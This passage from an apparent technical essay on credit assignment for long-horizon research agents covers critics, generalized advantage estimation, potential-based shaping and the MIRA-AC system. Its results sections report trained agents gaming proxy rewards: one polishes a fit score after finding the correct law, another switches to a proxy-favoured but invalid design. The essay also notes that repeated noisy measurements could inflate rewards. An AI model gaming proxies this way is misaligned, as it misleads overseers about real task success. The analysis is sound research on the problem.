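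But the trainer must first estimate those success rates. Estimating a rate of 8% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 740 finished projects that reached that point. Temporal-difference learning reduces the data needed mainly when many routes lead to similar situations, so that every project with a confirmed lead and nine investigations left helps to estimate the same value. If the critic wrongly values a confirmed lead at 4% instead of 8%, the control will look useless, however many projects the trainer runs.

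### Blending the two

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), lets the trainer choose a point between these extremes. It scores an action by a weighted sum of the residuals that follow:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, only the next change in the prediction counts. At 1 without discounting, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the return minus the current prediction, $G_t - V_\phi(o_t)$.

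Suppose a team runs the control, which confirms the lead, and then completes a successful replication. In month five a coding mistake ruins the main dataset, and the project fails. The table shows invented predictions and the resulting scores in percentage points, with no discounting.

| Event | Predicted chance of success | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control confirms the lead | 5% → 8% | +3 | +3 | −5 |
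| Replication works | 8% → 15% | +7 | 0 | −8 |
| Mistake ruins the dataset | 15% → 2% | −13 | −14 | −15 |
| Project fails | 2% → 0% | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The scores at $\lambda = 0$ are closest to a person's judgment of this project, but they depend entirely on the critic. They also reflect luck, since the control scores +3 only because the lead happened to be real. At $\lambda = 1$, everything in the failed project, including the good work, scores below zero.

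According to the 2015 paper, $\lambda = 1$ gives the right average however inaccurate the critic is, but with high variance. Lower values reduce the variance and introduce bias whenever the critic is inaccurate. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, derive the size of this bias for a fixed critic and an undiscounted final reward:

$$\text{bias} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{t<k}\lambda^{\,k-t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\,\psi_t\, e_k\,]$$

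Here $\psi_t$ is the policy-gradient term for the action at step $t$, and $e_k$ is the critic's error at a later step $k$. This error averages out unless it depends on the agent's earlier actions. If the critic overrates projects with impressive early plots, training with $\lambda$ below 1 will teach the agent to make such plots.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common starting value for $\lambda$. That is reasonable for 12 research decisions, since the last residual still has a weight of 57% in the first decision's score. But when a language model's actions are tokens, a residual only 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%, so the final reward would hardly affect the scores of early tokens in a long attempt. People who train language models therefore tend to keep $\lambda$ at or very near 1, and give up most of the noise reduction a lower value would bring.

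### Paying for progress without changing the goal

Rewarding an agent for intermediate progress can backfire. If every step towards a goal earns a reward and steps away carry no penalty, an agent can go in circles and keep collecting the reward. Similarly, a bonus for each promising pilot study could lead an agent to spend six months running easy pilot studies.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The trainer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$:

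$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Without discounting, the bonuses in a project add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because the potentials in between cancel. If the potential is zero whenever a project ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_1)$, which the agent can't change. The policy that was best without the bonuses is therefore still best with them. An agent that gains three points for a promising pilot study loses them if nothing comes of it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added transition reward can change the best policy in some environment.

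When the potential is the critic's value estimate, the original reward plus the bonus is exactly the temporal-difference residual $\delta_t$. A critic's step-by-step signal is therefore a safe shaping reward, even if the critic is poor, as long as the trainer sums the residuals to the end of the project. With $\lambda$ below 1, the later deductions that should cancel a bonus count for less than the bonus itself. In the table, the control keeps its three points at $\lambda = 0.5$ even though the project failed.

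The guarantee requires the potential to drop to zero when the agent stops a project early. Otherwise the agent could learn to stop while the project still looked promising. The critic must also stay fixed while the trainer scores a project, or the intermediate terms will not cancel.

A potential can come from any source, including an expert's opinion of how promising a half-finished project looks. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several methods that learn action values, shaping with a potential has the same effect as using that potential as the learner's initial estimates. A good opinion can speed up learning, and experience can correct a bad one.

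### When every attempt fails

Group-relative training provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. A critic can still provide one because it compares each attempt with a prediction instead of with the other attempts. The failed project in the table would get the same scores even if it were grouped with 19 other failures.

However, the critic's training data must include some successes. If similar projects in that data succeeded, the critic can detect that this one was going well until month five. If no project has ever succeeded, the correct prediction is zero at every point, so every action scores zero. The scores also depend on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, an action in a project with no reward scores $-V_\phi(o_t)$, which is never positive. The actions taken when the project's prospects were best therefore get the most negative scores, and the replication that worked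 can't get a positive one.

The trainer could avoid the zero update without a critic by running 20 different projects once each and using their average result as the baseline. A failed project would then score slightly below zero if at least one of the others succeeded. But every step of every failed project would get the same score, so the scores wouldn't show where a project went wrong.

### Critics on long computer tasks

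*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a critic with group-relative training on tasks in a computer terminal, such as finding which of hundreds of code changes introduced a bug and then fixing the bug. The trained model had 122 billion parameters and could make more than 300 tool calls in one attempt. Each attempt earned a single reward at the end, equal to the number of automatic checks it passed divided by 20. In the critic version, a critic as large as the model provided the only baseline, with $\lambda = 1$, and the model attempted each task once per update.

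On 89 separate test tasks, the success rate rose from 49.4% to 56.2% after 10 updates and 64.0% after 110. With group-relative training on the same tasks and hardware, it was 51.7% after both 10 and 20 updates. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to groups with identical rewards, the single score for a whole attempt, and making several attempts at each task instead of trying more tasks. Each group also takes as long as its slowest attempt.

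The comparison is less decisive than the final figure of 64.0% suggests. Yang and colleagues scored the group-relative run only up to update 20. Between updates 20 and 60, the critic-based run scored 55% to 57%. This put it three to six percentage points ahead of the group-relative run, but repeated tests of the same model can differ by about two points.

The critic also needed a lot of preparation. A standard measure of its quality is explained variance,

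$$EV = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G_t - V_\phi(o_t))}{\text{Var}(G_t)}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant guess, and negative if subtracting the prediction adds noise. An untrained critic started at −33.6 and stayed below zero for about half of its run. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the critic on a separate set of 14,601 tasks first, after which its explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. Attempting the same number of six-month projects would take about 7,300 years of project time.

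Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also rely on a critic with extensive pretraining. Their method, SAO, makes one attempt at each task and uses the result as soon as it arrives. It updates the critic twice for every update to the policy, and skips over text that the environment produced when it calculates the residuals. To keep the final reward visible in long attempts, it sets

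$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{1.5\,l}$$

for an attempt of $l$ tokens, so the final residual has a weight of about 51% at the first token whatever the length.

A 30-billion-parameter model trained with SAO solved 97.3% of problems in a maths competition, compared with 93.5% for group-relative training with the same stabilising changes. On real software problems, the SAO model solved 29.8%, compared with 27.0%. Replacing the critic with an average of each problem's eight most recent rewards cut the maths result to 79.8%. Hou and colleagues report that developers used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, so the method works at large scale. But they tested SAO on tasks with at most 300 turns.

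### Starting without a trained critic

SAO's pretrained critic is not public, so Bai and colleagues reproduced the method with a critic that started as a copy of the policy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with and without a Python tool. The table shows how many percentage points the reproduction was ahead of or behind group-relative training.

| Task | After 100 updates | After 500 updates |
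|---|---|---|
| Maths in a single response | −9.9 | −1.7 |
| Maths with a Python tool | −6.0 | +1.4 |

When policy training began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on the single-response task and −5 on the tool task. It reached zero, the level of a constant guess, at about update 30 on the single-response task and update 36 on the tool task. Bai and colleagues conclude that the early updates mostly followed the critic's errors. This fits the tool task, where the deficit appeared immediately, better than the single-response task, where the reproduction fell behind on its training problems only after about 50 updates, when the critic was already better than a constant guess.

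The solution is to start with eight attempts per task and train the policy by group comparison while the critic learns. Once the critic ranks successes above failures reliably enough, training switches permanently to one attempt per task, which happened at about update 140 in both settings. After 500 updates, this version solved 67.0% of the problems in a single response and 64.6% with the tool, compared with 63.6% and 61.8% for training by group comparison throughout.

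During the group phase, the critic predicts how much better or worse an attempt will do than its group, instead of predicting the reward itself. Otherwise it could improve its predictions just by recognising easy problems, without learning to tell good attempts from bad ones. Critics for research projects may have the same problem. A critic that has learned that blood-disease drugs succeed more often than cancer drugs can predict results better than a constant guess, but still not help decide whether a particular experiment was worthwhile.

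### The case for no critic

In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether the critic is worth using. Their method samples one attempt at each of 128 tasks and subtracts the batch's average reward from each attempt's reward. It rejects attempts from policies that have drifted too far from the current one, and weights the remaining attempts equally regardless of length. Without equal weighting, long failures dominated the updates and the model's responses grew longer. Within about 150 updates, 45.3% of responses hit the length limit.

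In a controlled comparison on competition maths, Hu and colleagues used 128 attempts to try either 128 problems once each or 32 problems four times each. Trying each problem once was ahead by an average of 0.43 percentage points over 30 evaluations, but trying each four times was ahead by 0.22 points in the last seven. Both differences are smaller than the usual change from one checkpoint to the next. The method stayed stable for 6,000 updates, and with it a 7-billion-parameter model completed 96.5% of simulated household tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

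Hu and colleagues' group-relative arm learned well once it had the same safeguards, so some of the trouble in Yang and colleagues' group-relative run may have come from unstable training rather than the lack of a critic. However, Hu and colleagues did not run a critic under the same conditions, and they acknowledge that one could assign credit more precisely across the turns of a long task. The question remains open because none of these studies compares a critic with a batch average on the same long tasks, with everything else equal. The limited evidence favours critics for tasks with many turns and gives little reason to use one for single responses.

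When a project takes six months, making only one attempt at each is an advantage because 20 teams could work on 20 different questions instead of repeating one. Each result could also be used as soon as it arrived. A batch average needs only a few dozen results, whereas training a good critic may take thousands.

### Judging actions far from the end

A critic can predict returns fairly well overall and still be bad at comparing actions. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested this on simulated household and shopping tasks. They took a partly finished task, sampled several possible next actions, and ran the task to the end several times after each one to estimate the action's true value. They then checked how often a conventional critic's ranking of pairs of actions matched these estimates. The critic did best near the end of a task, and its rankings were close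 to chance in the third of cases furthest from the end.

SCALE adds a second output to the critic that predicts whether the task will eventually succeed. It uses changes in that prediction as extra credit and gives them less weight when the predictions have been inaccurate. On a tool-use benchmark, SCALE scored 51.75%, compared with 48.00% without this weighting and 36.25% for an ordinary critic. It improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the best competing method.

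Liu and colleagues also prove that such a critic ranks two actions correctly, on average, if their true chances of success differ by more than twice its largest error. Running the control raises the chance of success by two percentage points, so this guarantee applies only if the critic's error is always below one point.

Explained variance would be a poor test of whether the critic was that accurate. Just after the control, a perfect critic would predict 8% for half the projects and 4% for the rest. Its explained variance would be only 0.7%, barely better than a constant guess, because nearly all the variation in results comes later. The much higher figures in Yang and colleagues' experiments come from tasks that have graded scores and differ in their number of checks, where much of the variation is easier to predict.

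### Progress that earns no reward

Better predictions don't always lead to a better policy. In preliminary runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues sped up the learning of the critic. Its explained variance first rose above zero at update 30 instead of update 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat.

They attribute this to the tasks and the reward. A critic learns to predict whatever the reward measures, so if hard tasks almost always score zero, it correctly predicts a low score for them. Suppose a project needs both a good dataset and a sound analysis, and the current policy always gets the analysis wrong. The project has no chance of success with or without a good dataset, so a perfect critic gives no credit for collecting one. The critic can detect progress only if the policy sometimes goes on to earn reward from it.

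Yang and colleagues responded by counting the checks each attempt passed. In an earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward, the larger model had improved only from 43.8% to 47.2%. They caution that the two runs also differed in their tasks, starting models and other details, so the effect of the reward alone is unknown. Someone also has to write the checks. Tasks in the main run had a median of four checks each, and deciding what to check is much harder in open-ended research.

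### Directions the policy always abandons

Because value depends on what the current policy would do next, a critic can correctly assign a low value to an excellent idea. Suppose one research direction begins with a pilot study that fails. A team that persists afterwards succeeds 20% of the time, but the current policy persists in only 5% of cases. Otherwise it switches to something else, too late, and succeeds 2% of the time. The value of choosing this direction is

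$$0.05 \times 20\% + 0.95 \times 2\% = 2.9\%$$

which is below the 5% average for all projects. Training therefore makes the policy choose it less often, although a more persistent agent would succeed four times as often as average.

The policy could solve the problem by learning to persist, but it has very few examples to learn from. If it chooses this direction in 1% of projects, it persists in one project out of 2,000 and succeeds that way in one out of 10,000. A batch of 1,000 projects therefore has a 90% chance of containing no such success. As the policy abandons the direction more consistently, the direction's value falls towards 2%, and the successes that could raise it disappear.

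Kirgis and colleagues' data-drift agent gave up on each approach after small tests. A critic trained on many runs like this one would learn to rate an approach as nearly worthless after one bad test, because its training data would include no runs in which an agent kept going.

The error guarantee for SCALE also depends on the policy visiting the relevant states. Let $\varepsilon$ be the critic's average squared error over the states the policy visits, and let $\kappa$ be the largest ratio between how common a state is after a particular action and how common it is overall. The average error after that action is at most $\sqrt{\kappa\,\varepsilon}$. If the critic is typically wrong by one percentage point, and only 1% of visited states follow the action, $\kappa$ is at least 100 and the error could be ten points. If the policy never takes the action, the guarantee gives no limit.

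Cancelling slow attempts saves time, but it can also hide some directions. Yang and colleagues started more attempts than they needed and cancelled the slowest, which in one update meant 48 of 561. They warn that this favours quick tasks and that the critic cannot learn from partial progress in cancelled attempts. In research, the same rule would remove the projects that take longest.

Trainers can reserve some projects for directions that the policy usually drops and require the agent to pursue them for a fixed number of investigations. In the example, 100 such projects would produce about 20 successes, enough to show that the direction was worth more than 2.9%. But they would use 50 years of project time to reassess a single direction, and its value could change within months as agents improve.

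### Forecasting experiments before running them

A model that forecasts research results could learn from the current policy's projects and also from other researchers' findings, including those in directions the policy never tries. Several studies have tested whether language models can forecast the results of single experiments.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a model can predict which of two research ideas will score better on a benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model was right 20.13% of the time before training on such comparisons and 77.1% afterwards. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, which makes it a better baseline than the untrained model. The trained model beats it by about 27 percentage points, which is still a large margin for a small model that was given no results from either idea.

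*TasteVal* (2026) measures how accurately models predict the numerical score of an AI experiment. It compares their error with the error from predicting that each experiment will score the same as the previous one, and with the error that random variation makes unavoidable. Models have closed half the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, future models will close 90% of it by October 2030, with a range from October 2029 to December 2031. Current models could already save a good deal of computing by identifying experiments with predictable results, which researchers could then skip.

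Models predict experiment results better when they are given knowledge from earlier experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests predictions on more than 2,600 experiments that used over 171,000 H100 hours. Knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. When models used their predictions to choose which experiments to run, this knowledge increased the best improvement they found by 15.8%. Knowledge from other settings increased it by 11.6%, so some of what the models learned carried over between settings. Adding research knowledge could help more than switching models or allowing more reasoning.

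Forecasts in the natural sciences are weaker. In *SciPredict* (2026), models correctly predicted 14% to 26% of experimental results, compared with about 20% for human experts. The experts were right 80% of the time on questions they judged predictable and 5% of the time on those they judged unpredictable, while the models' judgments of predictability didn't track their accuracy. Reliable confidence matters as much as accuracy in a critic, because if it is equally confident about everything, the trainer can't tell when to rely on the project's actual result instead of the critic's estimate.

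The forecasts in these studies cover only the next experiment, but a critic has to predict how the whole project will turn out. The outcome depends on later experiments, what the agent does with their results, and how someone judges the finished work. An experiment that is forecast to fail may also still be worth running, since the control is most useful when it rules out the lead.

Even so, an imperfect forecaster could be useful as a shaping potential with $\lambda = 1$, where its errors would add noise but leave the goal unchanged. Testing whether the forecaster reduced noise in long projects would require saving the records of many projects halfway through, collecting forecasts, and waiting for the results. The forecaster would have to beat a constant prediction of 5%. Predicting failure every time would be right in 95% of projects, and a test on 200 projects would include only about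 ten successes.

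## Giving credit to research decisions instead of every action

A critic can make a forecast after every token the agent writes, or only when the agent chooses what to investigate next. In Samanta and colleagues' training runs, an agent made at most 20 research decisions per project, while its language model read an average of 10.6 million tokens.

Giving credit only to research decisions removes some of the noise that each extra action adds to an update. A language model uses the same parameters to write code and to choose experiments, so if the update included the code, random changes to the model's coding would also disturb its research decisions.

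However, giving credit to decisions instead of actions doesn't make the final reward more informative. The earlier estimate that it would take about 475 projects for the signal to match the noise already treated the control experiment as a single action.

### Actions that last for weeks

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives a formal way to treat a long activity as one action in reinforcement learning, called an option. An option has three parts: a policy for carrying it out, a condition for ending it, and a set of states in which the agent may start it. The control experiment fits this definition. The agent can start the experiment when it has an untested lead, follows a laboratory procedure, and stops when the result is clear or two weeks have passed.

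Options take different amounts of time, and the agent chooses again only when one ends. The mathematical name for such a problem is a semi-Markov decision process. The value of taking option $\omega$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s, \omega) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma^{k}\, V(s')\big]$$

where $R$ is the discounted reward the agent collects while the option runs, $k$ is the number of time steps it takes, and $s'$ is the state in which it ends. With one undiscounted reward at the end of the project, $R$ is zero for every investigation except the last. Any earlier investigation is therefore worth exactly the expected value of the situation it leaves behind. In the six-month project, credit for the final result has to pass back through 12 steps instead of many thousands.

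Sutton and colleagues also show that an agent can do better by interrupting an option when a better one becomes available. An agent that reconsiders only when an investigation ends loses this benefit. If the control result is clear on day three, the other 11 days are wasted unless the instructions specify when to stop early.

Several training methods for language models already assign credit at more than one level. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes ArCHer, which estimates a value for each whole message in a dialogue, and HICRA, which concentrates updates on the tokens where the model plans. In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides at every turn whether to keep its current subgoal or write a new one. The decision to switch, the subgoal and the action each get their own advantage, which the paper proves reduces noise compared with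 ordinary generalized advantage estimation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 97.4% on the simulated household tasks and 83.3% on the shopping site, 6.6 and 8.3 percentage points above the best earlier method.

An agent that decides when a subgoal ends can make the extra level useless. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that on more than half of all turns, HiPER agents replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. The researchers added small penalties for switching too early and for keeping a subgoal too long. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, success on the household tasks rose from 83.3% to 91.4%, and the average subgoal lasted about four turns. Such limits would be harder to choose for research, where a sensible investigation may take an hour or a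 month.

### How MIRA divides the work

Samanta and colleagues, at Meta and Columbia University, fix the boundary in advance. In their system, MIRA (Meta-reasoning for Iterative Research Agents), each decision lasts until the investigation it launched is over. A project repeats four steps:

1. A persistent record holds the current result, the code, all past experiments (including failures) and notes from earlier investigations. It is a Git repository, the kind of version-controlled folder that programmers use.
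2. A curator selects the evidence that matters for the next decision and adds the task, the latest proxy score and the remaining budget. The result is the observation $o_t$.
3. The policy either ends the project or issues a work order, which gives an objective, the relevant evidence, criteria for success and a condition for stopping.
4. A new executor, a coding agent with no memory of earlier investigations, carries out the order, saves its results to the record and leaves a handover note.

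The policy and the executor then start again with empty contexts, so only the record carries over.

This division of labour helped even without training. On 30 hard proof problems, GPT-5.5 averaged 67.1% of the marks when it answered directly, and solved every problem in three separate trials when it ran inside MIRA. Most of the gap closed when the other systems were forced to keep working until they had written as many tokens as MIRA, so most of the difference came from persistence. On the four problems where a gap remained, MIRA more often went back to earlier evidence and tried a different approach. *SCOPE* (2025) notes that several older studies also attribute the benefits of subgoals mainly to better exploration. An improvement from adding a level of decisions therefore doesn't prove that credit assignment got better.

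### Rewarding improvement on the best result so far

MIRA's training environments provide a proxy reward after each investigation. Let $q_t$ be the quality of the agent's result after decision $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\bar q_t$ be the highest quality so far. The reward is the improvement in the best result:

$$r_t = \bar q_t - \bar q_{t-1}$$

When the rewards from decision $t$ onwards are added up, each intermediate best appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

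$$G_t = (\bar q_t - \bar q_{t-1}) + (\bar q_{t+1} - \bar q_t) + \dots + (\bar q_T - \bar q_{T-1}) = \bar q_T - \bar q_{t-1}$$

A decision's return is the best quality at the end of the project minus the best quality reached before the decision. An agent can't earn more by breaking its result and repairing it, and it loses nothing directly when a bold experiment fails. The table follows an invented project that starts with a quality of 0.20.

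| Investigation | Quality | Best so far | Reward | Return from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a first model | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Run a control, which rules out the lead | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Try a new direction | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Fix the new direction | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Refine the result | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The control received no reward of its own, although it saved the project from a false lead. Until there is a later improvement, the control gets credit only if the critic forecasts more progress after it than before. The critic might instead lower its forecast, as usually happens after bad news about a lead.

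Best-so-far rewards look like the potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell, but they lack the deduction at the end that cancels those bonuses, so they change the goal from final success to a high proxy score. They also reward luck when the proxy is noisy. If repeated measurements of one unchanged result have a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 20 will be about 0.037 above the true quality on average, and an agent could increase its reward by that much by repeating the measurement.

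### One forecast and one score per decision

MIRA-AC, the version with training, uses one language model as both policy and critic. Before each decision, the model reads the observation and answers a multiple-choice question about how much more the best result will improve, with options from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The forecast $V(o_t)$ is the average of these values, weighted by the probability the model gives each option. After the project ends, training moves those probabilities towards the actual return. For example, a return of 0.27 becomes a target of 30% on 0.2 and 70% on 0.3.

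Samanta and colleagues trained critics on 50 projects from one of four environments and tested them on 50 others. A critic that forecast once per decision had a root-mean-square error 0.110 lower than a similar one that forecast at every token. After five projects from the new environment, critics that had first trained on the other three had an error 0.053 lower than critics that had not. If this also held for longer research, a critic might need only a few projects from a new field, though it would still need many from other fields.

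Lower forecasting error doesn't guarantee better credit assignment. Liu and colleagues found that critics ranked actions almost at random far from the end of a task. They also found that the rankings became more accurate during training, but unevenly, while the critic's error fell at first and later rose again. Samanta and colleagues report their critic's forecasting error, but the critic never compares candidate work orders, and they don't report whether it would rank them correctly.

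Each decision gets one advantage from generalized advantage estimation, with

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{20\,T}$$

for a project with $T$ decisions. In a project of 20 decisions, the last residual still has a weight of about 95% in the first decision's score. The score is therefore close to the actual return minus the forecast before the decision. Suppose the critic in the invented project forecast a further improvement of 0.10 just before the control. The control then scores about +0.17. If the new direction had never worked, the same control would have scored about −0.10.

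The advantage multiplies the gradient term of every token in the policy's response, both the reasoning and the work order. The update excludes everything the curator and executor wrote. Across 400 training projects, the policy's responses made up 25.8% of the output tokens from decisions and execution, so the update excluded about three-quarters of the tokens that the trainer might otherwise have scored. The excluded share would probably be larger in a project with two-week investigations.

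MIRA-AC also avoids waiting for a whole batch of projects. Up to 32 run at once, and each switches to the latest version of the policy at its next decision. In a six-month project, an improved policy could be in use within two weeks, rather than only in the next project. The score for the project's early decisions would still take six months to arrive.

### Results in four environments

Samanta and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B, in four research environments:

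- **Symbolic regression:** find a formula that fits scientific data and predicts held-out measurements.
- **Physics discovery:** work out the law of a simulated world from up to 15 rounds of experiments, and explain it.
- **Architecture research:** improve a small neural network within a fixed computing budget.
- **BNLearn:** recover the exact graph of causes and effects among 14 to 34 variables.

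Each environment-specific policy trained on 100 projects. A general policy trained on 300 projects, 100 from each of the first three environments and none from BNLearn. Its critic, however, had trained on all four. The table gives results on the final evaluation, which the agent never sees during a project. Every figure is out of 100. For architecture research, the figure is the number of paired runs in which the trained policy beat the untrained one, so 50 means no improvement.

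| Reward and critic | Symbolic regression | Physics | Architecture | BNLearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50 | 8 | – | 76 |
| Final result, forecast at every token | 55 | 9 | 49 | 79 |
| Final result, forecast per decision | 58 | 9 | 43 | 82 |
| Final result, MIRA-AC | 65 | 6 | 49 | 56 |
| Proxy, forecast at every token | 55 | 6 | 49 | 63 |
| Proxy, one number per decision | 50 | 6 | 46 | 84 |
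| Proxy, multiple choice per decision | 59 | 8 | 53 | 76 |
| Proxy, MIRA-AC | 60 | 10 | 58 | 48 |
| Proxy, general MIRA-AC policy | 63 | 10 | 55 | 84 |

The general policy did better than the untrained one in all four comparisons, but the margins are small. With 100 tasks, the difference between solving 50 and solving 63 has a standard error of roughly 7, and the other three gains are smaller. Each configuration also had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

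Comparisons on the same tasks are more convincing. The general policy scored higher than the untrained one on 65 physics tasks and lower on 26, even though it fully solved only two more. In symbolic regression, it scored higher on 58 tasks and lower on 32. Some of the symbolic regression gain may have come from extra work, because the software forced the agent to continue after an incomplete step in 57 of the trained policy's projects, compared with 17 of the untrained policy's.

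With proxy rewards, the better of the two separate critics that forecast once per decision beat the token-level critic in all four environments. But a different one won in BNLearn than in the other three, and choosing the winner after seeing the results overstates the advantage. The multiple-choice critic alone beat the token-level critic by 4, 2, 4 and 13. With rewards for the final result only, the differences between those two were +3, 0, −6 and +3. None of the versions trained the executor, so the table doesn't measure how much MIRA-AC gains by leaving execution out.

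Proxy rewards were not consistently better than final rewards either. Three methods used both kinds in all four environments, giving 12 comparisons. The proxy did better in four, tied in two and did worse in six. A final reward is already informative when half or three-quarters of projects succeed, as in symbolic regression and BNLearn. The physics environment, where 8% of tasks were solved before training, is the closest to the six-month project, and no method solved more than two extra tasks there.

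These projects were also short. Samanta and colleagues ran MIRA for 24 and 48 hours on harder architecture problems, but they did not train the model in those runs, and they have not tested training with investigations that last hours or days. In the symbolic regression, physics and BNLearn environments, the agents were trained and tested on the same tasks, so the trained policies may have learned something about those tasks as well as how to choose investigations.

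### Where training made the agent worse

Training MIRA-AC on BNLearn with proxy rewards reduced the number of graphs it recovered from 76 to 48. This drop of more than four standard errors is the largest change from the untrained policy in the table. The general policy, which had no policy training on BNLearn, recovered 84.

A misleading proxy is an unlikely explanation, because BNLearn's proxy and final evaluation use the same hidden graph. Performance on the proxy's own measure also got worse, with the average share of graph errors removed falling from 96.7% to 90.6%. MIRA-AC recovered only 56 graphs even with final rewards, while policies with a separate multiple-choice critic recovered 82 with final rewards and 76 with proxy rewards. This suggests a problem with the combined design, perhaps that critic updates disturb the parameters that choose investigations. But MIRA-AC also started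 from a different checkpoint, and the experiments didn't separate the effect of the checkpoint from that of the design.

In other environments the proxy did mislead the agent. In one physics task, the executor found the correct law in its second investigation. The trained policy then used up the remaining experiments raising a visible measure of fit by 0.006 over six rounds, and the final score was below 0.001. The untrained policy checked the law and scored 1. In an architecture task, the trained policy switched to a design that scored 0.985 on the proxy but was invalid under the final evaluation. The untrained policy kept the intended design and scored 0.809.

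Acting on a doubt could also improve the score. In another physics task, the trained policy identified that the force's dependence on one property of the second particle was still unknown. It ordered an experiment that varied only that property, found the exact law and scored 1, while the untrained policy stopped early and scored 0.005. According to an AI judge that compared 400 pairs of projects, training raised the share containing a test between competing ideas from 16.8% to 28.0%, and lowered the share that got stuck on minor variations of an unproductive idea from 33.5% to 18.8%. These figures depend on the judge's labels and don't prove that the new habits caused the better results.

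### Good ideas, badly executed

When training leaves out execution, a good idea that the executor implements badly gets the same score as a bad idea. Suppose idea A would succeed 20% of the time if implemented correctly, but the executor does so only 25% of the time, and a faulty version never succeeds. Idea B would succeed 8% of the time if implemented correctly, and the executor does so 90% of the time.

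| | Success if correct | Correct implementations | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Idea B | 8% | 90% | 7.2% |

Training will favour B, which is the right choice for this executor. If the executor later implemented both ideas correctly 90% of the time, A would succeed 18% of the time, but by then the policy might hardly ever choose A. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that a better executor may change which decisions are valuable.

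MIRA-AC's rule can also credit the policy for an idea that came from the executor. In one symbolic regression task, the trained policy ordered a search for a better temperature term in a formula for stress in a material. The executor noticed that strain and temperature rose together in the data and changed the exponent on strain instead, which cut the largest error from 14.0% to 5.2%. The policy had directed attention to the right error, but under the rule its work order would get all the credit for the improvement.

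Different implementations of the same idea can give different results. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, made 3,048 attempts to implement ideas for improving a standard prediction model on 31 small machine-learning tasks. Correct programs for the same idea typically differed by about one percentage point in accuracy. In two experimental setups, the program with the best early score later beat the standard model by 0.48 and 0.80 points, while new implementations of the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks produced most of this gap, which was only about 0.03 points in the median task. Testing five programs per idea instead of one didn't clearly lead to better choices between ideas. A best-so-far reward can still overstate how good an idea is, because it keeps the score of the best program, which may have been lucky.

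Larger mistakes are common too. *EXP-Bench* (2025), which tested earlier agents on AI research experiments, attributes 39.71% of failures in the implementation phase to missing essential components. Unclear instructions may cause some of these failures. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) examined 660 research specifications, each with one known defect, and found that supplying the missing information raised the share ready to code from 14% to 98%. In MIRA, training should penalise the policy for a vague work order, which is its own mistake, but not when the executor ignores a clear one. The reward doesn't distinguish the two cases.

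One way to separate them is to train both levels, as Peng and colleagues do. They compare a subgoal with other subgoals, and an action with the usual actions under the same subgoal:

$$A^{\text{high}} = Q(s, \omega) - V(s) \qquad\qquad A^{\text{low}} = Q(s, \omega, a) - V(s, \omega)$$

If the policy chooses A and B equally often, the average success rate is 6.1%, and choosing A scores −1.1 points. Implementing A correctly scores 20 − 5 = +15 points, which gives the executor a strong training signal to improve. The policy could still stop choosing A before the executor improves. Training the executor would also bring back the long execution records that MIRA-AC leaves out, along with some of their noise.

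Evaluators can also judge a choice without carrying it out. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, showed eight models the results of a real project and asked which of two directions to pursue next. The models consistently chose the direction the project's authors had recommended in 45.0% to 67.5% of cases, compared with 25% for random answers. The score doesn't depend on execution, but the recommended direction may not be the one that would have worked.

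*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) instead had people carry out ideas from humans and from AI, and scored code quality and faithfulness to the idea separately from the results. People carried out both groups of ideas about equally well, so execution was unlikely to explain differences in the results. A trainer could make the same checks on an executor's work and count only the faithful attempts, which would take far less time than repeating a two-week investigation. In the example, however, counting only faithful attempts would score A at 20% and B at 8%, and a policy that followed those scores would succeed less often until the executor improved.

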